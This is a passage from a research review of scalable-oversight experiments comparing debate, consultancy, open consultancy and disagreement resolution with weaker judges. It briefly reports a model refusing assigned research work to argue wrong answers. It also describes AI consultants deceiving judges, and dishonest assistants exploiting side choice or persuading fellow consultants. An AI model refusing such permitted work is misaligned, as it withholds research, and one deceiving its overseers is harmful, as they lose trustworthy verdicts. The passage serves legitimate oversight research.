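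where T and F are how often she agrees with consultants who are defending the right answer and the wrong one. This is her balanced accuracy, so always agreeing scores 50%, and so does never agreeing. A consultant who knows more doesn't change this, because the researchers choose the side.

Know-or-defer doesn't work either, since the judge has no answers of her own. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, she initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. One of the two debaters always defends the wrong answer, so picking a debater at random also scores 50%. Debates on topics where judges already have opinions, such as the COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), may go differently.

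Assigning sides therefore removes both copying and answer quality as explanations for a high score, but it also makes the assistant wrong far more often than a real one would be. Michael and colleagues intend consultancy as a worst case of today's training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound truthful without being truthful. If the assistant could pick its own side, it would usually pick the right one, and a judge could again score well by copying its answer.

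### What the judges scored

| Assistants and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4, judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (published figure) |
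| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by a model (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Some of these numbers are only roughly comparable. The 60% for unaided people comes from 24 questions, and the debate and consultancy scores come from 47 different ones. The 89% comes from the people who tested the original data set, and Khan and colleagues expect careful readers to do better on their stricter selection of questions. Michael and colleagues estimated their 92.5% from how often debaters thought the official answer was arguable or wrong.

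Human judges did about ten points better with debate than with consultancy when the assistants were skilled people or GPT-4-Turbo. When the assistant was GPT-4, judges did about equally well with both protocols. Michael and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference to GPT-4's weak debating. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

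GPT-4 was also worse at deceiving the judge than human consultants, succeeding only 13% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% for humans. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer (87%) than when it was defending the right one (74%). Their 80% accuracy in consultancy with GPT-4 therefore owes a lot to how easily they could tell when it was defending the wrong answer.

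Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasive skill more systematically, using consultants of varying strength. They varied the strength mostly by changing how many versions of each argument the model could choose from. As the consultants became more persuasive, they gained more when defending wrong answers than right ones, and the model judge became less accurate. One possible reason for the larger gain on wrong answers is that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, so making them more persuasive mainly improved their defence of wrong ones. Human judges also found weaker models less persuasive as consultants.

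But the model judge was also far too agreeable. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that it agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. A judge that agrees 90% of the time can be at most 60% accurate, because even if it accepts every right answer, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones. So the 54% mostly reflects the judge's readiness to agree. Much of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy probably does too, since a debate has no single speaker to agree with.

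Arnesen and colleagues retrained their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts until it no longer favoured the consultant. They then trained consultants to persuade it. The consultants' success rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. The harm from stronger consultants therefore seems to depend partly on the judge.

### Quotations or judgement

Assigning sides to the debaters does not control for the evidence they give the judge. The judge starts with no knowledge of the story and by the end has read the lines that two informed readers considered most important. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 76%, and the quotations alone might explain that increase.

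The same kind of judge scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story, which gives an upper limit. Its main disadvantage otherwise was not having the text, and debate closed about 60% of the gap. This comparison doesn't show whether the speeches helped, because a judge with the whole story has both more evidence and more to search through.

In a less prominent comparison, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that contained only quotations from the text, only arguments, or the usual mixture of both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story. This judge was most accurate with quotations alone, and adding arguments made it less accurate because they helped the wrong side. The researchers still kept the arguments because they are more natural for people to read.

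This quote-only condition is nearly the missing arm in which the judge gets the evidence without the argument. However, the debaters knew that they could only quote, so they may have chosen more passages or different ones. A cleaner test would show new judges only the genuine quotations from finished debates. It would be worth running with people too, since 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire partway through the project said that they relied mostly on the quotations.

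Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much evidence helps a judge when there is no debate. They asked language models to find errors in AI-written text, with or without the source material that the text was supposed to respect. For each comparison, the judge, its instructions and the scoring stayed the same. On a public test set with a label for each statement, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Providing the source raised the score by about twenty points, while the choice of judge changed it by only about two, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

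In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the AI replied that the passages it had found didn't say. A judge who saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range. The judge could presumably spot a contradiction from the start, but it needed the passages to find this one.

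Judges need only a small part of a source if it is the relevant part. Kumar and colleagues found that judges given the most relevant 11% of a source still caught 98% of the errors they caught with the full source. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. So a debate that reveals only a few percent of a story could still supply most of what a judge needs. The comparison isn't exact, since many factual errors contradict a single sentence, while a question about a character's motives can depend on hints scattered through a whole story. The work also comes from a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers had written down and tested met the numerical bar they had set. But the effect of the source was far too large for either fact to matter much here.

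Quoted evidence could explain why judges do better with debate than with no help. It is less clear that it could explain why they do better with debate than with consultancy, because consultants quote more. In Michael and colleagues' sessions with people, judges were more accurate in debates even though they saw less of the story, about 3.5% (roughly 1,000 characters) compared with 5.8% (roughly 1,600) in consultancies.

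Judges in debates and consultancies saw different lines of the text. A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave out the passage that would refute it, and there is no opponent to quote it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues reported 74% for theirs. Debate may therefore help mainly by showing the judge the missing passage.

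Arnesen and colleagues tested this by adding two protocols that lie between consultancy and debate. The accuracies in the table are averages over debaters and consultants at different stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer in separate sessions, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
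| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, by writers who never saw each other's | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, by writers who could reply to each other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points separating debate from single consultancy don't depend on either side replying to the other. Four come from averaging, partly because it uses evidence for both answers and partly because it cancels any general tendency to believe or doubt the speaker. Another three come from putting the two cases side by side. The last two could come from refutation or from training, because the debaters had learned to argue against an opponent and the consultants had not. Single-round debates, which allow no replies, were as accurate as two-round debates. This fits poorly with the original case for debate, which relied on each side exposing the other's errors.

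The judge still has to decide which side's quotes better answer the question. In one debate about why a family in a story was travelling together, one side quoted a character who hopes to build up a community, and the other quoted a grandfather boasting about a hundred million dollars. But a judge who could already make this kind of decision before the debate would answer correctly once she saw the quotes, so her higher score wouldn't mean that she had become better at judging.

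In earlier experiments led by Alicia Parrish, judges could look at the passage itself for 90 seconds, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues think the judges may have learned more from skimming the passage than from the speeches. Those debates were also shorter and didn't let the judge ask questions, so access to the passage may not fully explain the result. But the result fits the evidence account, as does Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate helps less on tasks with no hidden text.

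### Better debaters before the same judge

Judges are also more accurate when the debaters are more skilled. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 versions of four language models and rated each version by how often it won. They then had each version debate a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. As debaters improved, they gained more skill at defending right answers than wrong ones, which made it easier for the judge to choose correctly. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated than when GPT-4-Turbo did.

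Arnesen and colleagues got the same result through training. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on human and GPT-4 debates, then had it debate copies of itself. For each turn they generated two alternative speeches, estimated how confident the judge would be in the speaker's side after each one, and trained the model towards the more convincing speech. The training did not use the correct answers. The model's win rate against its own earlier and later versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points.

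All four points of that improvement came from the debaters, who gave the judge an easier decision. The judge was the same model throughout and was never trained on these debaters' speeches.

The formula for splitting a gain between assistant and judge would wrongly attribute all four points to the judge, although the judge hadn't changed. It attributes a gain to the assistant only when p, the share of questions on which the assistant is right, goes up, and p is always 50% when sides are assigned. The formula was made for assistants that choose their own answers, so an experiment with assigned sides needs a different comparison.

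The comparison it needs is to hold the debates fixed and change the judge. Researchers can store debates from weak and strong debaters and give every stored debate to every judge:

| | Debates by weak debaters | Debates by strong debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before practice or training | A | B |
| Judge after practice or training | C | D |

The differences B − A and D − C show what better debaters contribute, and C − A and D − B show what the judge contributes. Arnesen and colleagues measured only the top row. Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to three models, so they have something like the full table for different judges. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge for debaters of every strength. This is a difference between judges, but because they are separate models, it doesn't show that any judge improved.

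The bottom row matters for human judges because people learn. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the right answer after every session and held regular meetings about what had gone wrong. They also began the consultancies months after the debates, when many judges had more practice. This order would tend to favour consultancy, so practice probably doesn't explain debate's ten-point lead, though it might explain part of either score. Testing the judges afterwards without help, the usual check for lasting improvement, would be pointless here because any judge would score about 50% without the story. Only new verdicts on stored debates or quotations could distinguish a better judge from a worse one.

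A further arm, in which the judge sees the trained debaters' quotations without their speeches, would show how the debaters achieve their gain. After training, the speeches in Arnesen's debates contained 96% more quoted words. The stronger debaters in the experiment by Khan and colleagues also used longer and more accurate quotations, and the correct side's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of human judges' wrong verdicts in debates. If the quotations alone raised accuracy by the same four points, the training would have made the debaters better at finding evidence rather than at arguing. A developer might be happy with either, but the difference matters for questions that no line of text settles.

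Arnesen and colleagues also report a figure that works as an assistant-alone baseline. Before the debater model's self-play training, they let it choose which answer to defend, and it chose the right one 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on the questions where the model chose correctly, and in 65.7% on the rest. So the judge did clearly better than chance even where the model chose wrongly, and its overall accuracy of 77% is eleven points higher than it would have been if it had copied the model's choices.

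This is good evidence that the judge and debaters together reach answers that the debater model doesn't reach alone, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers hadn't trained the debater model to answer questions, so 66% probably understates what it knew. The judge was also a much more capable model than the debaters, apart from not having the story, so it may have understood the quoted lines better than the model that quoted them. An overseer of superhuman systems would be less capable than the systems it oversees.

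### When the judge lacks a skill instead of a text

In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, a team at New York University describes how it tried to create that opposite position by asking people who couldn't program to judge arguments about computer code. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. The judges could see all the code and use a search engine, but didn't know enough to read it. Language models argued for the two outputs, with assigned sides as before.

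Five people took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies on the same four questions. The first used easy questions and GPT-4-Turbo, and the second used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Harder questions, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

Consultancy came out ahead, but only by three verdicts in twenty. Both mistakes in the first set of debates were on the same question, about a function that repeatedly subtracts 3 from 8 and writes down a remainder each time, which gives 222. The wrong option was 22, which is 8 in base 3, and the function looks very much like one that converts numbers to another base. With only four questions per pilot, one unlucky choice like this can decide the comparison.

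The team abandoned the project mainly because it couldn't get the models to argue well enough for wrong answers. The high consultancy scores were a sign of this, since consultancy was supposed to show that an expert model could fool a layperson, and the model hardly ever did. GPT-4-Turbo made vague arguments for wrong answers. When a judge pressed it to explain why a function that counts sentences starting with "I" would find one in "Hello world", it appealed to the function's abstract and metaphorical meaning. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes argued for the right answer instead. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the models defending the right answer also made mistakes on them.

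In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant defended the wrong one, but only about 66% when it defended the right one. People had shown the same pattern with GPT-4 as a consultant in the story experiments. The judges were noticing that the consultant argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, which takes no knowledge of programming. At least one judge also found the answer for an easy function by working through it step by step, without relying on the models, so the gap in skill was sometimes smaller than planned.

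With assigned sides, a judge who simply defers therefore scores 50%, but another shortcut remains. If a model argues badly whenever it has to defend a wrong answer, a judge can score well by noticing which speeches are evasive or contradictory. As an extreme case, Khan and colleagues describe a debater that always gives up when assigned the wrong answer, which gives the judge 100% accuracy. They chose the QuALITY stories partly because a long text contains enough lines that can make a wrong answer sound plausible.

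The search engine was meant to give the judges independent evidence, but they made only about two searches per session in the first pilot and fewer in the second. In several cases they searched only for the name of a variable, not realising that the programmer had made it up. One reader of the postmortem suggested that judges could ask both models what to search for.

The postmortem argues that the pilots are not a negative result for debate, because the setting never produced the persuasive, dishonest models that the test required. This is a fair reading, but it means the 80% scores are not evidence for debate either. The team suggests training models to mislead so that researchers can study oversight against an assistant that can lie well.

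## Assistants that choose which answer to defend

In the story experiments, researchers assigned each consultant its answer. A real adviser would choose its own answer and would usually be right. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that chooses its own answer, because this protocol is simpler than debate and harder to beat.

### Why a dishonest assistant might choose the truth

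Roger proposes open consultancy as a training method as well as a baseline. During training, the assistant picks an answer, argues for it, and gets a reward for convincing a non-expert. After training, nobody judges its arguments, and the answer it picks is the final answer.

Training an assistant to be convincing could make it honest about which answer it defends, even if it might be working against its users, provided that right answers are at least slightly easier to defend than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts a well-argued right answer 70% of the time and a well-argued wrong one 60% of the time. In standard consultancy, where a coin toss decides which answer the assistant defends, her accuracy is ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.40, or 55%. In open consultancy, an assistant that knows these rates and has learned to be as convincing as possible will always choose the right answer, so taking its choice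 as final gives 100% accuracy. If the two rates were swapped, it would always choose the wrong answer, and open consultancy would score zero while standard consultancy would score 45%.

Roger also describes a case where open consultancy beats debate. In this case, arguments vary a lot in how convincing they are from question to question, and those for the right answer are only slightly more convincing on average. If the average difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, a judge who picks the more convincing side of a debate is right only about 56% of the time. But an assistant that can't predict this variation does best by always defending the right answer. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with an assistant trained this way, would beat both standard consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories.

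One commenter under the post disputed the premise that the truth is easier to argue for. An expert can write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a layperson who sees only one of them may accept either. In a debate she sees both and can accept only one. So how convincing an argument is depends on what the judge reads alongside it, but the calculation for the noisy case assumes that it doesn't. Roger calls that example's assumptions somewhat unrealistic. If false arguments are sometimes more convincing, a dishonest assistant that can choose its side will use every such opportunity, while assigning sides by coin toss would give it only half of them.

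### What the choice does to the judge's score

When the assistant chooses which answer to defend, a judge who always agrees with it is right as often as the assistant is, instead of the 50% of the time she would be if the researchers assigned sides. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the assistant model picked the right answer on 88% of questions about an article, 84% of questions without an article and 71% of questions with images. On the article questions, this judge would score 38 points higher than with assigned sides.

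Deference also damages training. Roger notes that a judge trained alongside an open consultant could learn to trust it completely. The assistant would then earn the full reward for any answer, so training could no longer change its behaviour. He suggests that the judge should instead rate each argument as if a coin flip had decided which side the assistant argued. A commenter who had used the even split in earlier experiments raised a similar concern about judges who defer too soon. One remedy would be to concentrate supervision on the cases the assistant gets wrong, but this would move the mix of answers back towards half right and half wrong. The commenter accepted open consultancy as a baseline and thought it should be compared with *open debate*, in which a debater also chooses its side.

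### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran both open protocols alongside the assigned ones. In the main comparisons, the assistants were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two options. On three tasks, the assistants could read an article that was hidden from the judge. On five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions, the judge saw everything the assistants saw, so its only disadvantage was lower ability. The ninth task used images, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it.

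With assigned sides, the results depended on the type of task:

| Tasks | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| With a hidden article | Debate better | Debate better, except with Gemma 7B |
| No article | Debate better | Better with GPT-3.5, worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| With images | Debate better | No clear difference |

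Debate beat consultancy everywhere, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy with assigned sides is probably a weak baseline. Judges who could read the article did better than judges of any debate about it, even when the judge was Gemma 7B. On the tasks without an article, only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from debate (p = 0.037), and that result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four judges.

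These tasks without an article are the closest to the situation that worries oversight researchers, where the judge has all the evidence but can't reason well enough about it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the debater defending the right answer had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. Better arguments would probably not have helped much in those debates. Letting the judge reason step by step before the verdict didn't help either, and often lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

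### The same verdicts, counted differently

Kenton and colleagues produced the results for the open versions from conversations they had already run. For every question, they had one consultancy for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and they knew which answer the assistant model gave when asked directly. For open consultancy, they kept the consultancy that argued for the model's own answer and dropped the other. For open debate, they kept all the debates and labelled the debater arguing for the model's own answer as the *protagonist*.

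When a judge's accuracy differs between assigned and open consultancy, the difference can't come from how she judged, because both scores draw on the same set of verdicts and the researchers change only which ones they count. This makes the comparison unusually clean, but the judge didn't know that the assistant was defending its own answer. In practice, a judge who knew might defer even more.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to agree with the assistant when it was right and when it was wrong. Judges like this can't improve on the assistant. Suppose the assistant is right 84% of the time and the judge agrees with it 90% of the time in both cases. Her accuracy is then 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10, or 77%, compared with 84% if she had always copied the assistant's answer. She does worse because she rejects answers at random, and most of the answers she rejects are right.

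In open debate, judges agreed with the protagonist less often. They did somewhat worse than in open consultancy when its choice was right, and much better when its choice was wrong. The pooled accuracy almost completely hides this, because wrong choices are rare. The figures here are invented, but they follow the pattern that Kenton and colleagues found:

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
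| Judge's accuracy when the choice is right (84% of questions) | 92% | 82% |
| Judge's accuracy when the choice is wrong (16% of questions) | 10% | 55% |
| Pooled accuracy | 79% | 78% |

The judge of the open debate catches more than five times as many of the assistant's mistakes, yet her pooled accuracy is a percentage point lower. When the assistant is right 84% of the time, each point of accuracy a judge loses on its right choices cancels out about five points gained on its wrong ones. At 71% it cancels out about two and a half points, and at 98% it would cancel out 49. As assistants improve, pooled accuracy will increasingly favour judges who simply agree with them.

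The actual pooled results showed the same pattern. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy than open debate on questions about an article. On the other tasks, the two were about equal with the strongest judge, and consultancy gave higher accuracy with weaker ones. A reader who saw only these totals would conclude that open debate had no advantage. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the split, since noticing when the stronger model is wrong perhaps matters most if the verdicts are to serve as training rewards.

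Catching more mistakes doesn't by itself show good judgement, since a judge who picked a debater at random would catch half of the wrong choices. In the invented example, the judge of the open debate agrees with the protagonist 82% of the time when it is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong, so she can tell right choices from wrong ones. The consultancy judge's rates are 92% and 90%. The real judges gained much more on wrong choices than they lost on right ones, so their ability to tell them apart must have improved too.

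The unaided judge's accuracy should also be reported separately for the questions the assistant gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions the assistant gets wrong are harder than average, which would explain why judges did worse against wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. If an unaided judge is right on 55% of those questions and is still right on 55% after an open debate, the debate has only avoided the drop in accuracy that a consultant would have caused.

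None of this tests Roger's main prediction, because Kenton and colleagues prompted their assistants rather than training them to be convincing. Roger's method also takes the assistant's choice as the answer, so it would repeat every honest mistake the assistant made. The judge's verdicts would affect the answer only through the behaviour they reward.

### Scoring the incentive instead of the verdict

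Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues go further and argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the assistant picks any answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose sides on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score higher on judge accuracy than most protocols with a weak judge, although it involves no oversight.

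Their alternative, the agent score difference, ignores what the assistant would choose and asks what the judge would reward. The researchers run the protocol twice on each question. In one run the assistant argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability p(true). In the other it argues for the false answer, which ends up with a probability p(false). Then

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

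The two probabilities come from different conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, and an assistant is more likely to be believed if it tells the truth. If they are equal, telling the truth does not make it more likely to be believed.

This measure and judge accuracy can rank protocols in opposite orders. For example, in an open consultancy, the assistant might choose correctly 90% of the time, and the judge might give any answer the assistant defends a probability of 0.95. After a debate, the judge might give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on three quarters of the questions and 0.2 on the rest.

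| | Open consultancy with a trusting judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Agent score difference | 0 | 0.69 |

In the debate, arguing for the truth gains the assistant log 0.8 − log 0.2, or 1.39, on three quarters of the questions and loses it the same amount on the rest, for an average gain of 0.69. In the consultancy, the assistant scores the same whether it argues for the truth or a lie. The consultancy's high accuracy therefore depends entirely on which answers the assistant currently chooses to defend, and training with this judge would do nothing to preserve those choices.

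In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used squared errors instead of logarithms, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The formula then simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which is twice the discrimination, calculated with probabilities instead of approvals.

The experiment used 100 of the mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as assistants. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 out of 2. The judge alone scored 1.24, since an assistant rewarded for agreeing with a judge that is usually right also has an incentive to tell the truth. A single one-sided argument scored 1.23. Consultancy, where the judge could also ask questions, scored 0.28 to 0.37.

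Debate's lead over the unaided judge is small: the judge gave the right answer about three to five percentage points more probability, on only 100 questions. The drop in consultancy is much larger, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions also differed. Consultants were told that it didn't matter if their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge, while the prompt for one-sided arguments described a test of another model's reasoning. This may explain some of the difference.

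Judge accuracy and the agent score difference are useful for different purposes. Someone deciding how far to trust a set of verdicts, given the assistant that produced the arguments, needs judge accuracy. A developer who plans to use the verdicts as rewards needs the agent score difference to tell which behaviour they will encourage, because accuracy measured with a mostly honest assistant can be very misleading about this. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two measures coincide because each run contains the same two speeches.

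Like accuracy, the agent score difference doesn't isolate the judge's skill. With the same judge, it goes up if the assistant is better at defending true answers or worse at lying, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models being able to imitate a dishonest one reasonably well. An average can also hide dangerous exceptions. In the debate example the score difference is clearly positive, but on a quarter of the questions the assistant scores higher by lying. A capable assistant might learn to recognise those questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

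### When the assistants agree before the judge decides

In debate, the judge settles the disagreement between assistants. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask the assistants to settle it themselves. Two assistants answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the *crux*, the disputed premise or step behind the disagreement, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the conversation and gives the verdict.

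Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the consultants agree on. If they still disagree at the end, she nearly always picks one of their two answers, and the chance that she picks the right one, q, rises with her ability from a starting point of one half. A discussion that begins with one right and one wrong consultant can end with both right, both wrong or still split. The judge is right whenever both are right, wrong whenever both are wrong, and right with probability q when they remain split. Leaving out the rare exceptions,

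accuracy = P(both right) + q × P(still split)

Only q depends on the judge's ability. In the experiments, the consultants remained split in at most 4% of cases, so replacing a judge who tosses a coin with one who is always right would add at most two percentage points to accuracy. When the consultants agree on a wrong answer, the judge adopts it, even if she could have found the mistake by checking.

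Two consultants can also start with the same wrong answer. Suppose that out of 100 questions, both are right on 50, exactly one is right on 30, and both give the same wrong answer on 20. If discussion settles 62% of the disagreements correctly, a judge who accepts the resulting answers gets about 69 questions right. Even if it settled every disagreement correctly, she would get only 80 right, because the consultants agree on a wrong answer to the other 20.

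Jiang and colleagues tested only the middle group. They took difficult questions from three sets of expert-level exams and kept 620 cases in which exactly one of two consultants was right. The consultant pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The paper also reports how each judge and consultant scored alone, which many oversight papers do not.

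| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weaker consultant alone | 35.6% | 35.1% | 35.4% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |
| Judge after separate arguments from both | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

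Debate's apparent gain of almost 30 points over the judge alone could come entirely from narrowing the options to two, with no judgement about which is right. One of the two consultants is right on every question, so picking one of their answers at random would score 50%.

Disagreement resolution scored 12.9 points higher than debate and was ahead in 10 of the 12 combinations of exam, judge and consultant pair. It still scored 2.5 points lower than copying the stronger consultant. With GLM and Kimi, it scored 2.7 points higher than Kimi alone, but a difference that small could easily be chance with about 250 questions.

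Copying the stronger consultant requires knowing which one it is. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on subsets where each consultant was right about half the time, so copying either one would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, and its average works out at about 59%, compared with 42% for debate. This result is better evidence than the first comparison that the discussions tend to move towards the correct answer.

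The consultants account for almost all of the improvement. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, which helped only when that answer was right. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, Claude alone was right 63.6% of the time when it disagreed with GPT-4o. After the two had discussed their answers, the judges scored 38.6% and 37.5%. Claude had often given up a right answer during the discussion, and the judges accepted the wrong one that replaced it.

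The consultants' stated confidence would have given the judge little warning that an answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that confidence was well calibrated when a consultant kept or adopted the right answer and poorly calibrated when it kept or adopted the wrong one. But they counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75 and calculated the squared error separately for right and wrong answers, so a consultant that always said "high" would get an error of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. After switching answers, GLM-4.6 had errors of 0.07 and 0.55, which is consistent with expressing high confidence about 96% of the time in both cases.

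A more capable judge adds little when the consultants choose which answer to defend, and may do better with debate. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate for the weakest judges, but debate scored 3.7 and 2.8 points higher for the two stronger groups. This fits the formula, because the consultants in a debate always defend different answers, so every verdict depends on q.

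Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants sincerely look for the truth, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest participant. Their formula gives a reason to doubt the comparison. An honest debater keeps objecting to a false answer until the end, so the judge must still choose between two cases. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest consultant only needs to persuade the other consultant, and the judge will then almost certainly accept what they agree on.

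## A critic added to a fixed answer in code and logic puzzles

When two consultants settle a disagreement before the judge decides, they can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues rule this out by storing a strong model's solution before a weaker model judges it, so the experimental conditions differ in what the judge reads besides that solution. The judge always sees the whole problem, as in Kenton and colleagues' tasks without an article, where they found that debate rarely helped.

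### One answer, four ways of judging it

In the *answer-only* arm, the judge reads the problem and the stored solution. The consultancy arm adds two speeches in which the proposer (the model that wrote the solution) defends it. This is open consultancy, since the proposer argues for an answer it chose. In the *critic's-opening* arm, the judge reads the solution and a critic's verdict on it, but no speeches. The full debate adds two rounds of speeches by both the proposer and the critic.

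The critic is a second copy of the proposer's model. Its instructions describe a collaborative review in which it loses if it misses a fault or objects to a correct solution. In an earlier study, Elasky and Nakasako had already let participants choose their own positions, because they did not want to train models to argue for positions they believe are wrong.

The code tasks are 976 problems from CodeContests+, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden test cases. The logic tasks are the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and predict every cell of a new grid.

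| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by proposer's model alone | Solved by judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |

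The share of correct answers among those the judge assesses also roughly equals the proposer's solve rate, so it differs between pairings. Consultancy also makes judges more inclined to approve whatever they read. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1 instead of accuracy.

They also needed labels that would still be right after a critic had examined the answers. In their earlier debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the answers labelled wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks, and their later review flagged at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. One task required a program to return a value for every day between two dates, including both. For 1 to 10 January that is ten values, but the test required nine. A judge that approved a program returning ten would have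 been marked wrong, so a better judge could have scored worse.

In pilot debates on mathematics problems, a model sometimes reached the right final answer through an unjustified step. A critic that objected to the step would have been right about the reasoning, but its objection would have been labeled a mistake.

### The judges approved fewer wrong answers

Macro-F1 was 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three pairings, and there was no clear difference in the other two. The last two columns of this table are the published error counts divided by the numbers of right and wrong answers, with consultancy first and debate second.

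| Pairing | Change in macro-F1 | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | +14.0 | 95% → 95% | 61% → 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 | 99% → 100% | 49% → 22% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | +15.7 | 96% → 99% | 70% → 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | +1.4 | 93% → 95% | 42% → 42% |
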